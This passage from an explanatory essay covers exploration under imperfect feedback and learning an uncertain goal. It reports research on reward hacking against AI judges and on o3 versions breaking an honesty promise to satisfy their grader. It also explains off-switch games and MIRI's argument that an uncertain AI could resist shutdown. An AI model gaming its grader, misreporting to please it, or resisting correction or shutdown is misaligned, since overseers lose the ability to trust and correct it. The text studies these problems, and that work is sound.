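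This calculation assumes that humanity is safe while it reflects. Even a 0.1 percent risk of extinction per century would add up to nearly 10 percent over ten thousand years. Ord therefore thinks humanity should first reach "existential security", where such risks are low and stay low.

The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in a 2021 blog post. He argued that ordinary choices often add up to changes that are too hard to reverse, so preventing irreversible change for centuries would require very strong global coordination. A world government powerful enough to do this might itself be impossible to remove. People may also be unable to learn through discussion alone which way of life is best, just as the cheesecake-eater can't find the best recipe without tasting any.

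MacAskill thinks a true long reflection is unlikely, and suggests aiming instead for a "morally exploratory world" in which better ideas and institutions tend to win out over time. For instance, different societies could try different ways of living, and people could move to the ones they preferred. But this would require some lasting rules, such as a ban on one society conquering the others. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox, because humanity may have to make some commitments permanent to keep its other options open.

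## What if feedback is missing, costly or wrong?

The cheesecake-eater has to know how good a recipe is before it commits a billion galaxies to it. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that it can find out by tasting. Real feedback is often worse. A doctor may never hear whether a patient recovered, and a judge may consistently prefer long answers to good ones. Some defects in feedback only slow an agent's search, while others make further search useless or harmful.

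### Signals instead of rewards

In partial monitoring, a generalisation of the bandit problem, the agent sees a signal instead of its rewards or losses. The signal depends on the agent's action and the outcome, and the agent knows in advance which signal and loss go with each combination of the two.

*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter that can answer "spam", "not spam" or "don't know" for each email. A wrong label incurs a loss of 1 and a right one incurs no loss, but the filter gets no feedback on whether its label was right. Answering "don't know" incurs a loss of c and reveals whether the email was spam.

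The price c determines how fast the filter's worst-case regret grows with the number of emails, n. Regret here is relative to the best single answer for the whole sequence. The last column leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Class of problem | Spam filter | Growth of regret | For a million emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | "Don't know" is free | None | 0 |
| Easy | c is above 0 and at most 1/2 | √n | 1,000 |
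| Hard | c is above 1/2 | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | There is no "don't know" answer | n | 1,000,000 |

*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) introduced these four classes for problems with two possible outcomes. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the proof that every problem with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of them.

The hopeless filter gets the same signal whatever it does. Suppose it labels S of the n emails as spam. Its regret is n − S if all of them were spam and S if none were. One of these is at least n/2, and the filter can't learn which case it is in, however many emails it labels. A Bayes-optimal agent in this position has no reason to explore, so it immediately settles on whatever its prior beliefs favour.

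*On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) explains that easy and hard problems differ in how much reward an agent loses to get information. Suppose two options differ in average reward by ε. An agent needs about 1/ε² observations to tell which is better, and always choosing the worse one loses εn over n rounds. In an ordinary bandit problem, each test of the worse option loses only ε, so testing loses about 1/ε in total. The worst case occurs when this equals εn, which gives a regret of about √n. If each observation instead loses a fixed amount of reward, testing loses about 1/ε², and the worst-case regret is about n^(2/3). Explore-first also has this rate in ordinary bandit problems, where other methods do better, but no method can improve on it here.

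This is also why the spam filter's problem becomes easy when c is at most 1/2. Choosing a label is hardest when about half the emails are spam. Either label then has an average loss of about 1/2 per email, so the filter does no worse by answering "don't know".

### Paying to see the reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2016) studies an agent that earns a reward in every round but sees it only if it pays a fee. The fee might represent the cost of a medical test or the time of a person who judges the agent's work. This problem belongs to the hard class.

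With a known horizon, the optimal agent buys feedback for a while and then never again. If it skips the fee once, it enters the next round with the same information and less time to use it, so a fee that wasn't worth paying before still isn't. This gives the cheesecake-eater another reason to stop exploring suddenly. Unlike Feynman's rule, this reason also applies when rewards are noisy.

Many standard methods fail when feedback carries a fee. An agent that always chooses an action that might be best, as in Thompson sampling, never requests feedback, because an agent that knew the true averages would have no use for it. The Gittins index also fails, since the choice between two options can depend on a third.

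Judging one observation at a time fails too. Suppose the agent knows that option A pays 0.7 on average. Option B pays 1 or 0, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The agent must pay a fee of 2 to see a reward. One success would raise its estimate of B from 0.5 to 0.67, still below 0.7, so a single observation seems worthless. But two successes, which have a one in three chance, would raise the estimate to 0.75. The agent could therefore try B, try it again if the first try succeeds, and switch to B only after a second success. This plan costs about 3.2 on average in fees and lost reward, and it gains an average of 0.05/3 in each later round, so it is worthwhile if more than 193 rounds remain afterwards.

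Krueger and colleagues therefore propose estimating how many observations it would take to change which action the agent prefers. The agent makes those observations if their total penalty is small enough compared with the regret it expects from committing to its current preference. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more reliably than the others across low and high penalties.

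Sometimes an agent can see its reward only in certain situations. In examples from *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), it must press a button, carry a special item or work in an area with measuring instruments. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but sees what the coins are worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are as valuable as possible, so it takes the nearer one. In an ordinary bandit problem, it would see the disappointing reward and lower its estimate, but here it never sees the reward, so it keeps taking the small coin.

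*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) notes that the problem is hopeless if rewards are never visible. If they are hidden only in some situations, an agent may be able to infer them from similar situations where they are visible. For example, a baker can't cut into a wedding cake before the wedding, but can taste a small cake made from the same batter. The small cake won't reveal a problem that occurs only in large cakes.

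### Preferences that run in a circle

People often find it easier to say which of two cheesecakes is better than to score either one. In a dueling bandit problem, the agent picks two options in each round and learns only which one wins. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a search engine that mixes results from two rankings and records which ones users click.

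If one option beats every other more than half the time, the agent can find it and settle. But there may be no such option. Suppose an agent serves three diners with these preferences:

| Diner | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Lemon | Chocolate | Vanilla |
| Ben | Chocolate | Vanilla | Lemon |
| Cat | Vanilla | Lemon | Chocolate |

The agent repeatedly asks a randomly chosen diner to compare two flavours. Lemon beats chocolate two times in three, chocolate beats vanilla two times in three, and vanilla beats lemon two times in three. The group's preferences run in a circle even though each diner's preferences are consistent, so whichever flavour the agent settles on, another one beats it.

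Dudík and colleagues propose that the agent choose at random, with probabilities such that no option beats its choice more than half the time. They call this mixture a von Neumann winner, and a theorem by John von Neumann guarantees that one exists. Here the agent should choose each flavour a third of the time. If lemon instead beat chocolate 90 percent of the time, chocolate beat vanilla 60 percent of the time and vanilla beat lemon 70 percent of the time, the agent should choose lemon with probability 1/7, chocolate with 2/7 and vanilla with 4/7.

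A simpler rule is to choose the option that wins most often against a random opponent. With these unequal percentages, the rule chooses lemon, which wins 60 percent of the time, over vanilla, which wins 55 percent. But if someone adds a second, identical lemon cheesecake to the menu, vanilla's average rises to 60 percent and lemon's falls to 57, so vanilla wins although nobody's tastes have changed. Adding a copy does not affect the von Neumann winner in this way.

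An agent that follows the mixture may have finished exploring, since it can know every percentage exactly and still have no single option to settle on. But the mixture isn't always best, because comparisons don't show how strong people's preferences are. If Ann loves lemon and the others have only slight preferences, serving lemon every time could give the most total enjoyment. And if the agent knows who is eating, it can serve each diner their favourite.

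The same problem arises when developers train language models on people's comparisons of responses. Some methods treat this as a game between two models, each trying to produce the response people prefer. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that when three responses form a circle, the solution must give each of them some of the time. But in another of the paper's examples, the same circle exists alongside a fourth response, and the solution is always to give the fourth. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that when no response beats all the others, a model should keep giving varied responses to preserve the diversity of people's preferences.

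### The best-looking option is usually overrated

Feedback can also be plentiful but wrong. Suppose an agent measures many options once each and picks the one with the highest reading. The options' true qualities are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measurement errors have the same distribution and are independent of quality.

The best-looking of 1,000 options then has a reading of about 4.6 on average, but its true quality is only about 2.3. For the best-looking of a million, the figures are about 6.9 and 3.4. The reason is that an option can get a high reading by being good or by being lucky, and the highest readings usually involve some of both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula for normal distributions with an average of 0:

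expected true quality = reading × var(quality)/(var(quality) + var(error)).

Here the two variances are equal, so the agent should halve every reading. This is an example of the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

In this example, more search still raises the true quality of the agent's choice from 2.3 to 3.4. With perfect measurements, it would rise from 3.2 to 4.9. If the agent can't measure an option again, the errors don't change the point at which it should stop searching, because halving all the readings halves both sides of Feynman's inequality.

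If the agent can measure again, it should concentrate on the options that scored highest. Suppose it measures the top ten of 1,000 options another ten times each and chooses the one with the best average. This raises the expected true quality of its choice from 2.3 to about 2.9 and takes 100 extra measurements. Measuring all 1,000 options another three times achieves about the same quality but takes 3,000 extra measurements.

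Repeating a measurement helps only if the errors differ from one measurement to the next. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the score that an AI judge gives an answer as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's bias and random noise. Asking the same judge again averages out the noise but leaves the bias. If the judge always overrates long answers, more scores from that judge won't reveal it. To detect the bias, the agent needs a judge with different biases or some way to observe the true result.

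### When a high reading means nothing

Whether the best-looking option is good depends heavily on how common very large errors are. Suppose each option is equally likely to be good, with a true quality of 1, or bad, with a true quality of 0. The table shows the chance that an option is good, given its reading. Large errors are more common under the Laplace distribution than under the normal distribution, and more common still under the Student-t distribution, here with three degrees of freedom.

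| Distribution of errors | Reading of 3 | Reading of 10 | Reading of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t | 75% | 60% | 51% |

If errors are normally distributed, a reading of 10 is strong evidence that the option is good, because an error of 10 is far less likely than an error of 9. Student-t errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99, so a reading of 100 gives almost no evidence about the option's quality.

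In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result, assuming that true quality has a maximum and that errors are independent of quality. As an agent chooses from more options, the true quality of the one that looks best approaches the maximum if errors are normal, levels off below it if errors follow a Laplace distribution, and falls back to the average of all options if errors are heavy-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had shown that heavy-tailed errors can erase the gain from choosing the option that looks best even when quality has no maximum, provided that exceptional quality is sufficiently rarer than exceptional errors.

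An occasional glitch can have the same effect. Suppose quality and error are standard normal again, but one measurement in 10,000 is 20 regardless of the option's quality.

| Options measured | True quality of the best-looking option, without glitches | With glitches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

With 100,000 options, the agent almost certainly chooses an ordinary option that had a glitch. Measuring the top-scoring options again would expose this if glitches occur at random. It wouldn't help if the option itself caused the glitch, for example by including a sentence that confuses the judge.

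Gui and colleagues show that choosing the option with the highest reading can be worse than choosing at random if bad options have more variable readings than good ones, even when the errors are normally distributed. For example, if the errors have a standard deviation of 2 for bad options and 1 for good options, an option with a reading of 10 is almost certainly bad.

An agent may have no warning of this, because rare faults, like rare good options, may not appear in its early experience. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite sample can guarantee that choosing from more options would be safe.

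### Optimising a learned reward too hard

Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train a language model to get high scores from it. Gao and colleagues studied what happens as the language model gets better at scoring highly. Asking people to judge every answer would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments, then either selected answers that scored well on a proxy or trained a language model to produce them.

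As optimisation continued, the true score rose at first and then fell. When they chose the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, the true score closely followed

d × (α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selection changes the model's usual distribution of answers, and α and β depend on the proxy. The true score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger proxies and more training data raised the peak. Independent normal errors can't explain why the true score falls after the peak, because with such errors more selection always raises the true score. Gao and colleagues concluded that other kinds of error must be involved.

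Later work measures how much the amount of feedback limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the rule that the largest achievable gain grows roughly like

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on d². They liken the problem to choosing among normally distributed options with noisy feedback. The expected maximum of many normal draws also grows like the square root of a logarithm, so extra data helps only slowly. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, as they did in their experiments, raises √log M by only about 40 percent. The rule fitted their results well, though a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in several tests. Optimising harder than the data supports brings no further gain and risks making the true score worse.

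Whether the true score falls depends on the task. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 candidate answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the answers that the reward model scored in the top eighth were no worse than average. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, choosing the higher-scoring of two programs gave the best results, and choosing the highest-scoring of 32 lowered the share of correct programs by 5.9 percentage points. With three other reward models, any selection by score made the results worse.

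One remedy is to use accurate feedback to decide when to stop strengthening selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for several common selection methods, true quality has at most one peak as selection becomes stronger. A developer who can check some true results can therefore look for the point where they stop improving. Gui and colleagues did this with half their data and tested the chosen limit on the other half. In the six bad cases, the limit raised the share of correct programs by about nine percentage points compared with always choosing the best of 32.

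### Training against an AI judge

Many tasks have no simple test of success, so developers now often have an AI judge score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. The judge was the relatively weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three leading models checked the results.

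With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39 percent of the medical criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied, and later it rejected 65 percent. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the panel still rejected 15 to 21 percent of the newly marked medical criteria, but this share didn't grow and the HealthBench score kept improving.

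A newer weak judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes training a model on HealthBench with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The training score rose while scores from three stronger judges fell. The training judges sometimes gave high marks for information completely absent from the answer.

Better judges can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger judge, AI judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. In such a case, measuring again with the same rubric would only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

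*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step is a partial remedy. A model has less to gain from exploiting a weakness in one criterion if that criterion often doesn't count. All answers to the same question are still scored on the same criteria, so the comparison between them is fair. Leaving out 30 to 50 percent of the criteria worked best, and improved the scores a stronger judge gave on unfamiliar questions.

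### Models that side with their grader

When a grader rewards good work, it is hard to tell whether a high-scoring model is trying to do the task well or trying to produce whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders.

The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should differ in a predictable way. The researchers did not put the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise that it was being tested.

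They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
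|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or leadership on harmless matters of style. When the documents described a conflict only between users' and leadership's preferences, behaviour changed much less over training, so later versions were probably not just more responsive to the documents. The size of the trend varied between tests, and the results may not apply outside coding or to models that have had safety training.

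Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in coding tests. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

If a model's behaviour is aimed at the score itself, a high score means the model has achieved that aim. A more accurate grader would improve its behaviour where the model predicts it will be graded, but might make no difference elsewhere.

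In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a wrong objective becomes more dangerous as an agent becomes more capable. A robot with random controls will probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world to achieve it. They prove that, under certain conditions, an extremely capable agent that pursues a fixed proxy for good outcomes will do worse than one that acts at random, unless its designers give it an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount would produce valuable results, much as stopping optimization at the peak does for a learned reward. The proof assumes that most possible outcomes are nearly worthless and that the proxy never changes, so it doesn't cover an agent that keeps correcting its objective as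 it learns.

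## When should an agent that is unsure of its goal stop learning and act?

An agent can correct its objective as it goes if it treats the objective as something it still has to learn. How long it should keep learning depends partly on whose wishes it is trying to satisfy.

The cheesecake-eater has nobody to ask about its goal, but it can judge a recipe by its own reaction. An agent that bakes for somebody else has to judge the recipe by what that person says and does. The person may know things about the goal that the agent doesn't, so the agent has a reason to ask questions and to stop if the person tells it to.

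### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the baker's problem as a game between a person and a robot, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their actions, and θ, one or more numbers that describe the person's preferences. Only the person knows θ. The robot has prior beliefs about θ and updates them whenever the person acts. It doesn't adopt the person's desires as its own, so a robot that sees somebody make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

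In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips if θ was above 1/2 and two staples otherwise, and the robot would then make 90 of the same item. But a person with θ = 0.51 should make one of each, as long as the robot takes this to mean that she values them about equally and responds by making 50 of each. The total value is then 51, compared with about 47 (92 × 0.51) if she makes two paperclips. Making one of each is better for any θ between about 0.45 and 0.55. The person therefore has a reason to teach the robot, even though one of each is never the best pair to make for its own sake.

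The robot also has to know that she is teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot should conclude from an action depends on the person's whole way of choosing, including what she would have done with different preferences. Her choice of two paperclips means that θ is above 0.5 if she is ignoring the robot, and above 0.55 if she is teaching it.

An assistant can often start work long before it has learned the whole goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained the assistant in *AssistanceZero* to help players build houses in a version of Minecraft. The assistant couldn't see which of over 10^400 possible designs the player was building. It gained a point for each correct change and lost one for each mistake. It could dig the foundation knowing little about the design, but it needed to know much more to add the final decorations.

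A standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early attempts were mistakes. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the player's actions and the rewards, and used these predictions to plan. A simulated player working alone placed or broke 200 blocks and completed 71 percent of the house on average. With the assistant, the player placed or broke only 158 blocks, and together they completed 80 percent. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. When the assistant built some walls too high and the player removed one block, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

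### Letting a person say no

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Switching off is worth 0. If the person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, then proposing it beats the better of the other two choices by

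min(E[max(U, 0)], E[max(−U, 0)]).

This gain is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, so an unsure robot has a reason to leave its off switch working.

The gain from asking first can be very small, however. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which Rob, an AI assistant, is thinking of booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

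Neth notes that Rob might also mishear the answer. With the range from −10 to 90, booking without asking becomes the better choice if the chance that Rob confuses yes with no is just over 1.2 percent. Neth adds that the case for asking requires Rob to maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may prefer not to ask, in case the answer misleads it.

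The person may also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows quite well what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of whether something had gone wrong.

Even a person who never makes mistakes may lack information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where an AI helps a user delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system her computer has, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The table shows what running it is worth.

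| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the user should say yes only if she has version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that knows everything the user knows never needs to ask. Telling the user more doesn't always help, because in some games the AI then asks less often under the best plan.

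### Helping someone who is still learning

In these games, the person knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who is still learning what she wants. In each round, she asks for an arm, and the robot pulls either that arm or another one. She sees the reward, but the robot sees only her requests.

If she already knew her favourite arm and only occasionally asked for the wrong one, the robot could always pull the arm she had requested most often. Its total regret would then stay below a fixed limit, however long the game lasted. But this method can fail if she is still learning. If she always asks for the arm that has done best so far, unlucky early results can stop her from ever asking for a better arm again, and then the robot won't pull it either.

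The robot can prevent this by exploring on her behalf. Chan and colleagues prove that average regret falls to zero if the robot keeps trying every arm, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm she has requested most. This holds as long as she requests the arm with the highest average so far more often than any other.

They tested trained robots in simulations with four arms and 50 rounds. The table shows how much the robot's help changed the total reward.

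| How the simulated person chose | Robot trained for this method | Robot trained for someone who already knew her favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Best so far, with occasional random choices | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Same arm after a success, another after a failure | +3.8 | −2.0 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Upper confidence bounds, with some randomness | +2.4 | +1.3 |
| Gittins index | −0.7 | −1.5 |

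A robot that mistook experiments for settled preferences usually did more harm than good. (The small loss with the Gittins index arose because the robot's training was only approximate.)

The person who gained most from the robot's help used a rather poor method. She changes arms after every failure, so she never settles on one and loses reward at a steady rate if she plays alone. But she asks for the same arm again if it produced a reward and a different one if it didn't, so the robot can infer each result exactly from her next request. It can then follow the best possible bandit strategy as though it had seen the rewards itself. A person who explores more skilfully may reveal less about the rewards.

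Chan and colleagues also tried a version where the robot either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose. The trained robot first pulled all the arms to give the person some experience, then watched what she chose, then kept pulling the arm that seemed to be her favourite. When the person already knew her favourite, the robot skipped the first stage. The people were simulated and followed simple rules, and a robot trained for the wrong rule often made things worse, so the results may not carry over to real learners.

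### What another answer is worth

Suppose an action A is worth 1 if the agent is right about its goal and −20 if it is wrong, while doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent is right with probability p, taking A is worth p − 20(1 − p) on average. An agent that could first find out for certain whether it was right would take A only if it was, which is worth p on average.

| Confidence that A is good | Value of acting now | Value of getting a perfect answer first | Gain from the answer |
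|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.02 |

At 90 percent confidence, the agent would do nothing without an answer, so an answer is worth 0.9. Above about 95 percent, it would act anyway, so an answer is useful only because it might prevent a mistake. If the time or annoyance of asking amounts to a loss of 0.05, the agent should stop asking once its confidence passes 99.75 percent. At 99.9 percent confidence, a perfect answer is worth 0.02 if the agent will do A once, but 20 if it will do A a thousand times.

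As an agent grows more confident, an unreliable answer stops being useful sooner than a reliable one. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer 5 percent of the time. If an agent that is 99.9 percent sure that A is good hears "no", it is still 98.1 percent sure, so it will act whatever the person says. It has no reason to ask, even if asking has no downside. The same is true at any confidence above about 99.7 percent.

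### Fully updated deference

Some researchers hope that an AI that is unsure of its goal will let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it has misunderstood the goal. MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, disputes this in *updated deference*. MIRI argues that the AI would do better to stay on, learn everything it can about the goal by observing people, and then pursue that goal itself. Once the AI expects to learn nothing more, it acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible, exactly as if it had been sure of that average from the start. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist being switched off now. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

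Designers can't avoid the problem by making the AI believe that it has no way to learn its goal from people. The AI defers to people only if it expects their actions to serve its true goal. If their actions depend on that goal, it can learn about the goal by watching them.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to switch it off, pointing out that it doesn't yet know the colour. It asks them, learns that the colour is red, and no longer needs them. The AI was unsure about its goal, but it couldn't have learned from any answer about colours that people didn't want the paperclips.

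In replies included in the post, Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, objects that this AI is certain that people want paperclips, which could happen only if its prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. With a better prior, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If the goal it finally learned were slightly wrong and gave people 99.9 percent of what the right one would, they would probably still be much better off than without its help.

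Yudkowsky says that an AI stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of getting it, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks that any learning rule people know how to write down would by then have led the AI to something far from human values. An AI with a perfect rule still wouldn't let anyone correct it, though it wouldn't need correcting.

Action A supports part of each position. The agent does stop asking before it is certain, as Yudkowsky says. But if its 99.9 percent confidence is accurate, it makes a mistake only once in a thousand such cases, and asking every time might do more harm than the mistakes. According to the post, the disagreement depends on whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nothing can correct. In that case its confidence figure is misleading, and it will refuse help when it needs it.

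Carey argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that designers should assume an AI's design will contain errors, and that the AI should accept correction even if parts of its code are wrong. A guarantee that depends on one small, carefully checked component is therefore safer than one that requires the AI's whole prior to be right.

An AI may refuse to switch off even without such errors. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds and two possible actions. If the person rejects the first action and tells the AI to switch off, the AI learns that this action is bad. But 99 rounds remain and the other action might be good, so it stays on and proposes that one. The post's remedy is to also let the person answer "wait". She can then reject a single proposal without ending the game, and the AI can take an order to switch off to mean that nothing it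 could propose is worth doing. This works only if she knows how the AI will interpret the order and doesn't give it by mistake.

### Stopping while still wrong

Incomplete learning applies to goals as well as options. Suppose the agent starts 90 percent confident that A is good and can ask about it as often as it likes. Each answer is right nine times in ten, errors are independent, and each question lowers the agent's payoff by 0.03. A "yes" multiplies the odds that A is good by nine, and a "no" divides them by nine.

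The optimal agent does A once it has heard two more yeses than noes, and gives up on A once it has heard three more noes than yeses. Until then, it keeps asking. If A is bad, the agent still has about a 1 in 81 chance of doing it. If A is good, it has about a 1 in 740 chance of giving up. An agent that makes either mistake has still followed the best possible plan and has no reason to ask again. A smaller penalty for asking would make these mistakes rarer, but would not eliminate them.

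This result depends on several assumptions. Asking must have some downside, or the agent could go on asking until it was practically certain. Answers must be imperfect, or it would ask only once. The agent must also learn nothing about the goal after it stops asking. If it did A repeatedly and people could complain without any effort on its part, the complaints would eventually change its mind. Finally, it must expect the goal to stay the same. Otherwise it would have reason to check again from time to time, as it would with options whose value changes over time.

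Free complaints are therefore a useful safeguard, provided that people can survive and reverse A. They don't help if the agent misinterprets them.

### Preferences that behaviour can't reveal

Suppose somebody always chooses lemon cheesecake over chocolate. She may prefer lemon and choose what she likes, or she may prefer chocolate and reliably make the wrong choice. Both explanations predict her choices equally well, so the agent can't learn anything about which is true, however many choices it watches.

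In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove that this problem is general. They separate a person's preferences from her planner, the process that turns preferences into actions. Any preferences are compatible with any behaviour if the agent can assume a suitable planner. This is true even if the agent can already predict everything the person will do, so more exploration can't help.

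Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the simplest explanations of a person's behaviour include several that nobody would accept, so favouring simplicity is not enough to identify what she wants. She might want exactly what she does at every moment and so never make a mistake, she might have no preferences and just behave that way, or she might be perfectly irrational and always do what she wants least. These are all simpler than the ordinary explanation that she wants to be healthy but gives in to temptation. Any explanation also has a reversed version that is about as simple, in which she has the opposite preferences and pursues the opposite of what she wants.

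An agent that believed a person wanted the opposite of what she chose would take an order to stop as encouragement. Asking her what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because her answers are also behaviour that the agent has to interpret. The agent needs some assumptions that it can't get from observation, such as that people usually choose what they like when the choice is simple. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. An agent with the wrong assumptions can become more confident in the wrong goal as it keeps learning.

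*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a further doubt, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure. If Berlin is right, a person may have no single utility function for the agent in an assistance game to discover, and an agent that is only unsure which function she has doesn't allow for this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that agents should allow for incomplete preferences, where a person neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Such an agent would sometimes have to conclude that there is no right answer to find.

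### Preferences that the agent can change

Exploring can also change the tastes an agent is trying to learn. Someone who eats lemon cheesecake every day for a month may come to prefer it. If lemon is also the easiest flavour to make, an agent that wants to satisfy her final tastes has a reason to serve lemon from the start, even if she would otherwise have come to prefer another flavour.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem, mainly through the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Success is worth 10 to a banker and 1 to a doctor. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. It will ask its mother even if doing so carries a penalty of 1, because it would get 9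 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Yet asking her makes it worse off by the standards of either goal.

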